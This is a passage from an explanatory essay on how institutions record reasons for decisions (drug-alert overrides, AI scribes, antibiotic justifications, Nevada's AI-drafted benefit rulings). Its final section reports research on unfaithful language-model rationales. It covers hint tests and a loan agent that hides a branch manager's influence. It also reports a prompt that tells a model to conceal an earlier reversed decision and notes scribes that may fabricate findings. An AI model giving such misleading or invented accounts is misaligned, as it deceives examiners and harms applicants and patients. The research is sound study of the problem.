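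Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked reasons like this against patients' charts at 36 primary care practices in Massachusetts. They chose the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and took eight overrides at random from each. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, then read the charts for those 338 to see whether the prescriber had done what the reason implied.

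| Reason the prescriber chose | Overrides checked | What the chart showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Monitoring done in 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Dose adjusted or monitoring done in 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Enough time on both drugs in 63 (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | Possible reason elsewhere in the notes in 70 (88%) |

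The most common reason was the least reliable of the four. A doctor who selects "will monitor" may intend to order the test, so the entry isn't false at that point. It becomes misleading later, when an examiner treats it as evidence that the monitoring happened. Because Slight and colleagues chose the prescribers who overrode most often, the typical prescriber may well do better than 36%.

Prescribers who chose "Other" from the menu were asked to give a reason, but only 18 of the 98 wrote anything. Most of the others had a plausible reason in the patient's chart, often that the patient had taken both drugs before. An empty field was therefore poor evidence that the doctor had no reason.

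By subtraction, about 97 of the 158 inappropriate overrides included the promise to monitor, compared with 121 of the 338 appropriate ones. At face value, this gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.6, which would make the promise a mild warning sign. But the reviewers sent overrides that gave certain other reasons to chart review when they might otherwise have rejected them, so the stated reason helped determine which group an override fell into. The figures can't support an exact ratio, but they make it doubtful that an examiner could learn much from the promise alone.

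The reasons recorded at other hospitals were even less informative. *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug-drug interaction alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six US veterans' hospitals. Prescribers had to give a reason for overriding the most serious alerts, but 53% of their responses were "no reason provided". Researchers rated only 20% of the reasons as useful to the pharmacist checking the prescription.

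*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that the most common reason selected for overriding an alert at two Saudi hospitals was "physician approved override", which is true of every override a physician makes. Staff typed their own reason in fewer than 1 in 200 cases, and 68% of those entries were meaningless characters such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

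Better menus of reasons don't seem to solve the problem. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (2020) compared ten US sites and found 177 different reasons, with 3 to 100 available at each site. Three categories still accounted for 78% of overrides: the prescriber would monitor or take precautions, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of a warning about blood pressure in kidney patients, 650 of 742 overrides came with a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

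Doctors were copying notes and choosing stock reasons without language models. Clicking a stock reason takes the same time whether or not the doctor has considered the drug interaction, so what Stephenson calls the ignorance tax was already close to zero. Requiring a reason can still change what clinicians prescribe, as a trial of written justifications for antibiotics found.

A model could write a much better reason for Mr Grant's doctor: "Simvastatin 20 mg with new amlodipine 5 mg. Muscle risk acceptable at this dose. Creatine kinase to be checked within 12 weeks." The specific wording doesn't make the doctor any more likely to order the test, but it names a test and a deadline, so a pharmacist or a simple program could look for the order 12 weeks later. The menu gave an examiner so little evidence that little would be lost by using a machine-generated reason, which could be an improvement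 if somebody checks it. If nobody does, the main effect is to replace "Gjgfh", which at least shows that nobody gave a reason, with a sentence that appears to record some thought.

### Reasons for opening a restricted record

Hospitals face a similar trade-off between protecting patients' privacy and giving doctors immediate access to records in an emergency. Many systems let staff open a restricted record without waiting for permission if they identify themselves again and give a reason, which staff call "breaking the glass." The American Medical Association's guide *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* describes this requirement as documenting a "specific business reason" for accessing the record.

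The value of a recorded reason for emergency access depends partly on how often staff use that access. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves, and about 45% of users had done so. When self-authorisation is that common, a record of it does little to identify who was snooping.

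A nurse on the ward and a nurse who is curious about her neighbour could both give "Needed for patient care" as their reason for opening a chart. "Patient arrived with chest pain at 14:10" is more useful because an examiner can check it against the admissions system. But a language model connected to the chart could write that second reason for either nurse. If the neighbour did arrive with chest pain at that time, the reason would be accurate, and the curious nurse would have a more convincing excuse than she would have bothered to write herself. The examiner would have to check whether she was on shift and assigned to the patient, which a reason she typed herself would not have established either.

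Hospitals often required even less of users who released records. In the 2013 HHS Office of Inspector General survey, only 27% of hospitals made users give a reason before exporting, transferring or printing patient data. An agent that logs a reason for every page it releases would create a record that most of those hospitals lacked. Someone would still need to check its reasons against the request and the chart.

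### Notes made from a recording

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a note, which the clinician then signs. This is easier to justify than having a model write reasons after the event. Mr Grant's April note was wrong because the doctor started from January's note. A scribe would have started from the April conversation, and if nobody had mentioned his lungs, it would have had no basis for describing them.

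Human notes also set a low standard. Berdahl and colleagues used audio or video to check how much of each note they could confirm, while an AI scribe writes its notes from audio. A doctor who finishes 20 notes in the evening has only memory, a template and yesterday's text. A fair test would compare both kinds of note with the same recordings and count false statements and omissions separately, instead of asking whether the machine ever makes a mistake.

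But a recording captures only what people said, and much of an examination is silent. If the doctor listens to Mr Grant's chest without commenting, the scribe should leave it out, and the note will understate the work. If the scribe adds "lungs clear" because such notes usually contain those words, it has fabricated a finding in the same way a template does. Doctors can avoid omissions by speaking their findings aloud, though a doctor can also say "lungs clear" without having listened to the patient's chest.

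The recording protects less well against generic or invented reasons. Suppose the doctor tells Mr Grant, "Let's get a scan of that knee," without explaining why. A cautious scribe would write only that the doctor ordered a scan. A less cautious one might add that the scan was appropriate because the pain had persisted despite treatment. Mr Grant did mention the pain, so the note describes his symptom accurately, but the doctor may have ordered the scan because Mr Grant asked for it, in which case the note gives the wrong reason.

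Longer notes and higher bills are harder to interpret. In the Oregon data, which predate AI scribes, notes tended to be longer when someone other than the main author, such as a technician or a human scribe, wrote more of the text, though this link was much weaker than the one for copied or templated text. Because AI scribes can easily produce long text, they could lengthen notes further unless the hospital sets them to be brief.

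If a clinic bills more of its visits as complex after it adopts an AI scribe, the scribe may be documenting work that doctors never had time to write down, or it may be writing up small talk as clinical work. Suppose the clinic used to bill 40 of every 100 visits as complex and now bills 50. The notes for the ten extra visits could all look well supported. If recordings of the visits confirm eight of those notes and contradict two, the scribe has mostly corrected an old underpayment. If they confirm two and contradict eight, it has mostly inflated the bills. A payer who sees only the notes and the codes can't tell which has happened, and neither can anyone else if the clinic deletes the recordings once the doctor has signed.

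### Letters for and against treatment

The knee scan may also need prior authorization, which means the insurer must agree to pay before the scan takes place. The doctor's office writes a letter explaining why Mr Grant needs the scan. The insurer approves the scan or sends back its reasons for refusing, and the office can appeal a refusal. A language model can write all of these letters.

Suppose an insurer covers a scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. "Imaging is medically necessary to guide treatment" is generic, and a reviewer would be right to ignore it. "Mr Grant completed six weeks of physiotherapy without improvement" is the detail the insurer wants, but it is false if he went twice and gave up. A model that knows the insurer's criteria but has only a vague note to work from may write it anyway, as a busy receptionist might. The model can also repeat an old error from the chart.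 If somebody once wrongly pasted "completed physiotherapy" there, the letter will be wrong even though it cites the chart correctly.

Refusals can have the same faults. "The request does not meet our criteria" gives Mr Grant no specific reason to answer. "The records show no physiotherapy" is false if the physiotherapist's notes were on page 12 of the fax. A model that reads all the pages might avoid that mistake and explain exactly what is missing, which would help both the patient and the doctor. But it could also write a detailed justification for refusing Mr Grant's request when nobody had considered it.

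Machine-generated appeal letters will probably help patients whose doctors used to give up. Some clinics can't spare an hour of staff time for an appeal, and a patient's chance of treatment shouldn't depend on whether they can. But doctors were also more likely to spend that hour on patients who badly needed the scan, so once the office can appeal every refusal, an appeal is no longer a sign of need. The insurer can also refuse more requests without spending more on explanations. The physiotherapist's attendance record would settle Mr Grant's case faster than another exchange of letters, and the insurer could get it with one request.

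## What changes when the decision-maker no longer writes the reasons

Someone who has to write down the reasons for a decision may change it while looking for them. Suppose Ms Lane has had a chesty cough for a week and asks her doctor for antibiotics. The doctor diagnoses acute bronchitis, which is usually viral, so antibiotics rarely help. If prescribing takes one click, the doctor may do it to end the visit pleasantly. If she has to type a reason first, she needs a fact to support it, such as signs of pneumonia, so she may listen to Ms Lane's chest again. She also has to consider why rest and a follow-up call wouldn't be enough. If the only reason she can think of is "patient wants them", she may cancel the order.

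A language model with access to the chart could fill in the field for her: "Productive cough for seven days with disturbed sleep. Antibiotic started to reduce risk of complications." The description of the cough would be accurate, but the doctor would never discover that she had no justification to enter.

### Typing a reason for an antibiotic

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, tested this kind of prompt on 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They randomised whole practices, not individual clinicians, and gave each practice none, one, two or all three of these changes for 18 months:

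- Accountable justification: a clinician who ordered an antibiotic had to type a reason, which would appear in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record would say "no justification given". Cancelling the order left no note.
- Suggested alternatives: the software offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- Peer comparison: a monthly email told clinicians whether they were among the "top performers" at avoiding unnecessary antibiotics.

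The outcome was how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections, such as acute bronchitis, that don't call for them.

| Group | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Fall beyond that in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (not statistically significant) |

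Having to type a reason prevented about 70 unnecessary prescriptions per 1,000 such visits, beyond the fall in the control group. That fall was larger than the effect of any single change, perhaps because all the clinicians had received training on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching. In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, prescribing for these infections also fell sharply, from 24.7% to 5.2%. This left little room for any one change to make a difference, and the researchers found no significant effect of asking for reasons.

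The larger trial can't show why typing a reason worked. Some clinicians may have reconsidered the order. Others may not have wanted colleagues to see a feeble reason in the record, or may have cancelled the order because that was the quickest way to avoid typing. A model that fills in the field weakens all three effects, because the clinician doesn't have to think or type, and the reason no longer looks feeble.

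The trial's follow-up gives a rough idea of what might happen then. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) measured prescribing 12 months after the interventions ended. Hedt and Gersema, in *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, report that the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who no longer had to give reasons, while it fell from about 14% to 12% in the control group. The gap between the groups shrank from about 8 points to 2. Clinicians seem to have prescribed less because they had to write a reason each time, and most of the benefit disappeared when they stopped. A machine-filled field differs somewhat from no field, since the clinician still sees a reason and might object to it.

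After peer comparison ended, the rate of unnecessary prescribing rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%. A clinic that lets a model write its justifications could therefore keep much of the benefit by sending peer-comparison emails instead. But to send them, the clinic must know which prescriptions were unnecessary. For bronchitis, it can tell from the diagnosis. To rank pension advisers on unsuitable transfers, someone would first have to review the files and judge whether each transfer was suitable.

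### When having to answer for a decision helps

Clinicians in the trial wrote down reasons that might never be read. Psychologists have separately studied how people think under accountability, the expectation that they will have to justify themselves to someone.

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment. Some were promised anonymity. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose politics they either didn't know or knew to be liberal or conservative. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and others afterwards. Trained scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who saw only the barbarity of executions scored 1, while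 someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person scored 3.

| Average complexity of thoughts | Wrote before taking a position | Wrote after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't have to justify themselves | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Audience with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal audience | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative audience | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Accountability made people think in a more complex way only if they hadn't yet taken a position and didn't know what the audience wanted to hear. Those who had already taken a position mainly thought of ways to defend it, and accountability made their thinking simpler, even though they had known from the start that they would have to justify themselves. People who knew the audience's politics and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position tended to move their opinions towards the audience's.

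All the participants wrote, so writing alone can't explain the differences. Whom they expected to answer to mattered, as did whether they could still change their minds. The differences are small on a seven-point scale, though, and a more complex view of capital punishment isn't necessarily a better one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led this work, told Beck (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps when people respect the audience, don't know its views and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. His review with Barbara Mellers, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, draws on a 1999 research survey by Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock. The review lists studies in which accountability made people pay more attention to evidence against their views, and others in which it made them defensive or more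 willing to persist with a failing investment.

Much compliance writing doesn't meet these conditions. British pension advisers know that the FCA presumes a transfer is unsuitable, and they usually write the report after settling on a recommendation. The research suggests that such an adviser will mostly look for reasons to support the recommendation. If a model writes the report instead, little self-critical thinking is lost, because the adviser was doing little of it. The antibiotic prompt appeared while the clinician could still cancel the order with one click, so a model that fills in that kind of prompt probably does more harm to decisions than one that writes up a completed sale.

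Working professionals can respond to accountability differently from volunteers in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which accountability sometimes led real agency staff to emphasise information that would be acceptable to the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information. An adviser who knows which reasons pass a file check faces a similar temptation.

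Tetlock and Mellers also describe how holding people accountable for their procedures can become a ritual, with staff putting their effort into looking rigorous to their superiors. A language model could take over this work and leave them more time for the decision. How much decisions improve would then depend on whether employers let staff keep that time.

### Nevada's five-minute rulings

*Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use a Google AI system in unemployment benefit appeals. A worker who loses a claim for benefits can appeal to a referee, who decides the case after a hearing. The state's employment department planned to have the system read the hearing transcript and documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. The department expected this to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

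A referee would review each recommendation and, if they agreed, sign and issue it. If they disagreed, they would revise the document, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. Disagreeing would therefore take more work than agreeing and would draw attention to the referee, though the investigation could help the department find faults in the system.

Suppose Mr Ortiz, a warehouse worker, lost his job after missing three shifts. His employer said he never called in. At the hearing he said he called his supervisor each time, and the supervisor admitted that Mr Ortiz might have called once. A referee who writes the ruling has to decide what happened on each of the three days, and may realise while writing that nobody asked about the phone records. If the system drafts the ruling instead, it could write that Mr Ortiz "failed to provide adequate notice" and quote the employer accurately.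 The referee could read that draft in five minutes without noticing the missing question.

Five minutes isn't enough to check the draft against the hearing. People speak about 9,000 words in an hour, and a transcript of that takes roughly 36 minutes to read. A referee who had conducted the hearing would remember some of it, and that memory would be Mr Ortiz's main protection.

Mistakes could also be hard to correct. Pasquale quotes legal experts who warned, in press coverage of the plan, that a district court can't substitute its judgment for the referee's. If the referee signed a wrong finding about the phone calls, a court might have to accept it.

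Slow rulings hurt claimants too, because someone who is owed benefits may be unable to pay rent while waiting. But the department could have chosen a time between three hours and five minutes. If the system produced a draft and the referee spent an hour checking it, each referee could still decide three times as many appeals as before.

### Can an official delegate the thinking?

Even if the drafts were accurate, Pasquale would object to referees signing them without working through the case. He accepts that some decisions need little or no explanation, such as issuing a fishing licence automatically or ticketing a driver filmed going through a red light. But he argues that when a decision requires weighing facts and arguments, the official must do that thinking.

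He rejects the reply that the AI is just another clerk, for two reasons. First, he argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world the clerk has experienced, while a language model only predicts the next token, or piece of text, so in his view it can't understand what losing benefits would mean to Mr Ortiz. Second, some areas of law require the decision-maker to consider the case personally, so a good summary isn't enough, whoever writes it.

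The claim about prediction is the weaker of the two, because describing how a model produces text doesn't show how often its rulings would be right. A department could measure that by comparing the model's rulings with those of experienced referees. The claim about personal consideration would stand even if the model made fewer mistakes than people do.

Pasquale supports this with *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that some First Nations women considered sacred. A statute required the Minister to consider representations about the land, but he relied on a summary of the key ones instead of reading them. Justice Burchett held that the Minister had to apply "his own mind" to the issues. Staff could help him find out what the documents said, but he couldn't rely on their assessment of the arguments' merit. Justice Kiefel said that a Minister who reads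 only a summary is considering somebody else's view of the representations.

This leaves some room for machine help. A referee could use a model to find every mention of a phone call in a transcript and then decide whether to believe Mr Ortiz. If the model's draft already said that the employer was more credible, and the referee simply accepted it, the referee would be relying on someone else's assessment in the way Burchett ruled out. Pasquale thinks the Minister in a later immigration case, which had more than 700 pages of submissions, should have had to consider the core arguments but not every page.

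American law puts more weight on explaining a decision than on considering it, but it does require some deliberation. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis discuss a plan by the US DOGE Service, a federal cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations. A person would have had 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency working this way would have given up its duty to deliberate. They cite a federal appeals court that said relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider public comments. Relying on a fair summary might well be lawful, and Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional.

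*AI and The Ordinance of Reason*, an essay in The New Digest, defends the opposite position for legislation, arguing that AI is only a way of setting down law, like pen and paper. This is persuasive when a person has already worked out what to do and why. It's less persuasive for Mr Ortiz's appeal, because the AI output also indicated whom the referee should believe.

### Clerks, prosecutors and rubber stamps

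Long before language models existed, officials signed reasons that other people had drafted, sometimes people with a stake in the decision. Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018), in *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, studied challenges to death sentences in Harris County, Texas, where prosecutors write proposed findings of fact for the judge. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping*, judges adopted the prosecutors' findings in 96% of the cases studied. The Center adds that courts often sign them without correcting typos or changing the headings, and that later courts must then defer to the findings.

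Prosecutors may have had the better case, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the judges were wrong. But a judge who signs a document with its typos intact probably hasn't used it to test the prosecutor's argument. Even without machine-generated text, the duty to make findings didn't force the judge to think.

In his article "Rubber Stamps", the law professor Adam Samaha defends some rubber-stamping, which he defines as someone with formal authority following another person's view without serious second thought. In his abstract, which appears in Notice & Comment's *Ad Law Reading Room*, he calls the case against it in government "surprisingly limited". Officials with too many decisions may get better results, with acceptable downsides, by trusting staff than by thinking briefly about each one themselves. In a review for Jotwell, Daniel Walters adds that rubber-stamping can be a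 rational way to oversee low-priority decisions. He also notes that giving the staff member formal authority would often take less effort, because it removes a step.

For Nevada, Samaha's defence depends on how good the system's recommendations are. If the system decided appeals more accurately than overworked referees, signing its drafts quickly could help claimants. The referee's signature would then add little, and the state might do better to say openly that a machine decides and have referees spend their time on disputed cases. If the system was often wrong about contested facts, a quick signature would only make its mistakes harder to challenge.

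A human drafter can also warn the person who signs about problems with a decision, which a language model may not do. A clerk who sets out to justify denying Mr Ortiz's appeal may find that the evidence won't support it, and can tell the referee. The clerk has then done the thinking in the referee's place. Ascher and Lewis warn that models can be sycophantic, agreeing with whatever the prompt assumes. If a model can write a plausible ruling either way, the signer gets no warning from it unless somebody prompts it to look for problems. The Texas prosecutors were unlikely to warn the judge either, because they wanted the judge to sign.

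Samaha lists ways to make officials think harder and expects the effective ones, such as live explanations and audits of how carefully people considered their decisions, to be expensive. Personal sign-offs and waiting periods are cheap but have little effect. He also says that machines that write reasons cheaply make rubber-stamping easier to hide and harder to stop. A wrong heading could reveal that a Texas judge had not read a draft, but a machine's draft can have the right heading and the judge's usual phrasing.

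### Reviewing a draft that is already there

Nevada's plan relied on the referee to notice when the draft was wrong, but reviewers sometimes miss obvious errors. Pasquale cites two US federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders. The orders misquoted state law, included invented quotations and mentioned people who weren't in the case. Two examples don't show how often this happens, and invented quotations are easier to catch than a wrong result in a draft that gets every fact right.

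Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, offers a formal model of how a first draft affects the person who edits it. In one part of the model, a writer with a fixed amount of time produces drafts and checks each against the evidence:

number of checked drafts = total time ÷ (time to write one + time to check one)

Suppose a referee has 180 minutes, and a draft takes 60 minutes to write and 30 to check. The referee can write and check two drafts. If a machine writes them instantly, the referee can check six, perhaps including one that argues for Mr Ortiz and one against him. This could make the ruling better than a handwritten one. But if the department cuts the total time to five minutes, the referee can't fully check even one. The benefit in Fourie's model comes from spending the saved time on checking, and Nevada's plan would have removed that time. *The brief on my desk is good*, a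 Daily Journal piece by someone who checks legal briefs, describes how the checking falls to the next reader when a brief's author no longer does it.

Another part of the model describes how the first draft can bias a reader. Leaving out random error, the reader judges each possible version by

perceived quality = true quality + α × similarity to the first draft

where α measures how strongly the first draft pulls on the reader. Suppose a ruling for Mr Ortiz deserves 7 points and a ruling against him deserves 5, but the machine's draft rules against him. Give the ruling against him a similarity of 1 and the ruling in his favour a similarity of 0. If α is 1, the referee sees 6 points against 7 and corrects the draft. If α is 3, the referee sees 8 points against 7 and signs it.

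In the model, α rises when the reader is less certain about quality. Fourie also conjectures that it is higher for people with weaker judgment. If both are right, a draft has the most influence over inexperienced referees in difficult cases, where a second opinion is most needed. Fourie doesn't estimate α from data. An informative first draft can also improve a referee's judgment, for instance by reminding them of testimony.

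Fourie distinguishes between putting an argument into words and forming the first explicit account of the problem. The machine does both in an answer-first process, while in an author-first process the person works out the problem and the machine does much of the wording. Fourie suggests that people who let the machine form the first account may also learn less, which would leave them less prepared for later decisions. This depends on how they work, because people can also learn by checking and revising drafts.

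Nevada could have used an author-first process by having the referee write down the result and the fact that decided it, in two sentences, before seeing any draft. In Mr Ortiz's case, the referee would have had to state in the second sentence whether Mr Ortiz called his supervisor. A referee who couldn't complete that sentence would know to ask for the phone records, and the machine could still write the rest of the ruling. Ms Lane's doctor could similarly type "signs of pneumonia" and leave the full sentence to the software. Either of them could also have a model write the short version, so the process helps only if they use the short version to decide.

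## Whether a machine's stated reasons match how it decided

Ms Novak, a hypothetical applicant, asks a lender for £9,000 to buy a van. An AI agent reads her file, declines the loan and logs a reason: "Existing repayments take up 38% of monthly income, leaving little room for another loan." The figure is correct, but her file also contains a line from a branch manager who has never met her: "I expect this one to be a decline." When somebody deletes that line and runs the agent again, it approves the loan.

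The agent's rationale isn't fully faithful because it leaves out the decisive consideration. An examiner who checked every word against Ms Novak's bank statements would still find nothing wrong.

### Reasons written before and after the decision

A language model produces text one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the agent writes out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it writes "decline", the decision can depend on that reasoning. If the agent writes "decline" first and the lender's software then prompts it for an explanation, the explanation can't have influenced the decision. The model generates it from the file and the word "decline". The explanation may name what led to the decision, but nothing in the process ensures that.

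*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told a model to secretly choose one of ten options. The model had not made a choice at that point, because every run had the same text and therefore the same internal state. Once the model had named an option, its explanations fit that option. But when the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, the model recovered that reason. So a later explanation can be accurate if the real reason is already in the text.

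Even when a model writes its reasons before its answer, the reasons may not affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test for this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* by replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the written reasoning.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares models' choices between risky options with and without a request for an explanation. Four of seven reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, made much the same choices either way. Two others changed their choices only when the researchers asked for a full mathematical explanation. A lender that tests its agent without asking for reasons, then has it log detailed reasons in use, may get different decisions from the ones it tested.

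A rationale also depends on what the prompt asks for. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) includes a loan-decision prompt that tells the model its earlier decision was wrong and asks for a new one. It instructs the model to write the message to the applicant "as if this is the initial evaluation" and to analyze the mistake in a separate field. This is a research tool, not a lender's practice, but an applicant who received such a message couldn't tell that the model had first decided the other way, while an examiner with the full output could.

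### The standard test

Testers change one input that shouldn't matter, see whether the decision changes, and then see whether the rationale mentions that input. Suppose a tester takes 1,000 applications that the lender's agent approves and adds the branch manager's line to each. The agent now declines 60 of them. In 15 of those 60, the rationale gives the manager's view as a reason. The result is

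acknowledgment rate = changed decisions whose rationale credits the input ÷ all decisions the input changed

which here is 15/60, or 25%.

The line made no difference to the other 940 decisions, so their rationales can omit it without misleading anyone. If the tester counted all 1,000 files and found the manager's view in 115 rationales, the rate would be 11.5%, but it would not separate harmless omissions from misleading ones.

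Most researchers run this test on quiz questions, with a hint as the added input, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." *CRoS* (2026) uses hints that point to wrong answers and counts only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but answers as the hint suggests with it. The rationale must also say that the hint influenced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava point out that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint played no part, so searching for keywords can give the wrong result.

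### What the hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) recounts that they planted cues, such as an expert's supposed answer, and found that the cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. They also tested questions that invite social stereotypes, and the models often justified stereotyped answers without mentioning the characteristic that had driven them, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026).

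In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young repeated their design with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 41,832 runs. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) covers 11 models tested in December 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Test | Models | Cases counted | Chain of thought acknowledged the hint |
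|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hint changed the answer | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Hint changed the answer | 39% |
| Young | 12 open-weight models | Hint changed the answer | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model |
| Mehta | 11 models | All trials with a hint | 20.7% |

Mehta's figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. Young's rates also depend on the scoring method, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But even the lower rates in the table are well above zero, and the best model in Young's test acknowledged about nine hints in ten. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did, so an examiner can't apply one general figure to whichever model a lender uses.

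How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's test, models acknowledged 53.9% of hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the kind most like the branch manager's line. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In Chen and colleagues' study, chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that acknowledged it. A reader who took length as a sign of a full account would have been misled.

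Reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The working text mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the answer did in about 33%. In more than half, only the working text mentioned it. The comparison relies on keywords, so some mentions may not have credited the hint with any influence. Even so, a lender that keeps only the short answer probably discards the text most likely to mention the branch manager.

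Telling the agent to list everything that influenced it can reveal real influences, but it can also produce false reports. When Mehta told models to look for hints and report them, they reported every hint in the main experiment. But when a question contained no hint, they still reported one in 68.2% of trials, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 points. If the lender's agent named the branch manager in nearly every file, whether or not the manager had written anything, examiners would soon ignore those mentions.

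### When leaving something out is misleading

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling a rationale unfaithful just because it omits a hint. A short text can't list everything that affected a decision, so an omission may only mean that the rationale is incomplete. In their version of the hint test, on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought counted as unfaithful, but the three-dots check often showed that the same chains did affect the answer. Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains of thought for each question. With the professor's hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was a hidden label or a visual mark.

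This is a fair objection to using the hint test to detect lies. The objection is less useful to an examiner, because a lender files one rationale per decision, not sixteen. If the missing factor is improper, Ms Novak has the same complaint whether the omission makes the rationale unfaithful or only incomplete.

Leaving out a valid reason can also do harm. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) studied cases where fixed rules, such as those for US public housing, led to a denial and a language model explained it to the applicant. One family had assets above the limit and owned a suitable home, either of which made it ineligible. The model mentioned only the assets. Its explanation was true and cited the right regulation, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

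Arunkumar V tested 20 models on denials that had several reasons. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, the applicant would remain ineligible however they changed the facts cited. The best commercial models gave the applicant a possible way to qualify in 92 to 99% of cases. A language model that checked whether the stated reasons were correct approved nearly every explanation, but a strong model that checked whether acting on the explanation would make the applicant eligible found most of the failures. An examiner reading Ms Novak's rationale could likewise ask whether she would get the loan if she paid off her other debts.

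### Tests in finance and medicine

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, used a task closer to compliance work than quiz questions are. The researchers asked eight models to match 100 invented clients with financial advisers. Each client profile had 18 facts, such as age, goals and assets to invest. The model picked one of 13 advisers and named the three facts that had influenced it most. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value and counted how often the model picked a different adviser.

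In 57.6% of responses, at least one fact the model did not name mattered more than the least influential fact it named. This test is hard to pass because it compares the most influential of 15 unnamed facts with the least influential of three named ones. Across all clients, the facts that models named most often were mostly the ones that mattered most (a correlation of 0.90). A firm could therefore learn a good deal about its system from thousands of rationales, but an examiner with one client's file should put much less trust in the three facts it lists.

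Some lenders may use an ordinary scoring model to make the decision and a language model only to describe it. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tests this arrangement by giving language models the measured weight of each input in a credit score. GPT-4o-mini put the applicant's checking account first regardless of its weight. Models also made mistakes when a fact counted in the applicant's favour but sounded bad. In one German data set, having no checking account improved the score, but some explanations presented it as a drawback. The small models made this mistake more often, and they correctly reported whether a fact had helped or hurt only 71 to 76% of the time. A reader who couldn't see the weights would probably find the wrong explanation more convincing, because it fits common sense.

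Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found an improper influence on models' decisions that the models left out of their stated reasons. They gave two small Gemma-2 models summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They also located a pattern of activity inside each model associated with Black patients and artificially strengthened it. The share of patients the models judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. None of the reasons the models gave mentioned race, and one cited the patient's stress, anxiety and medication instead.

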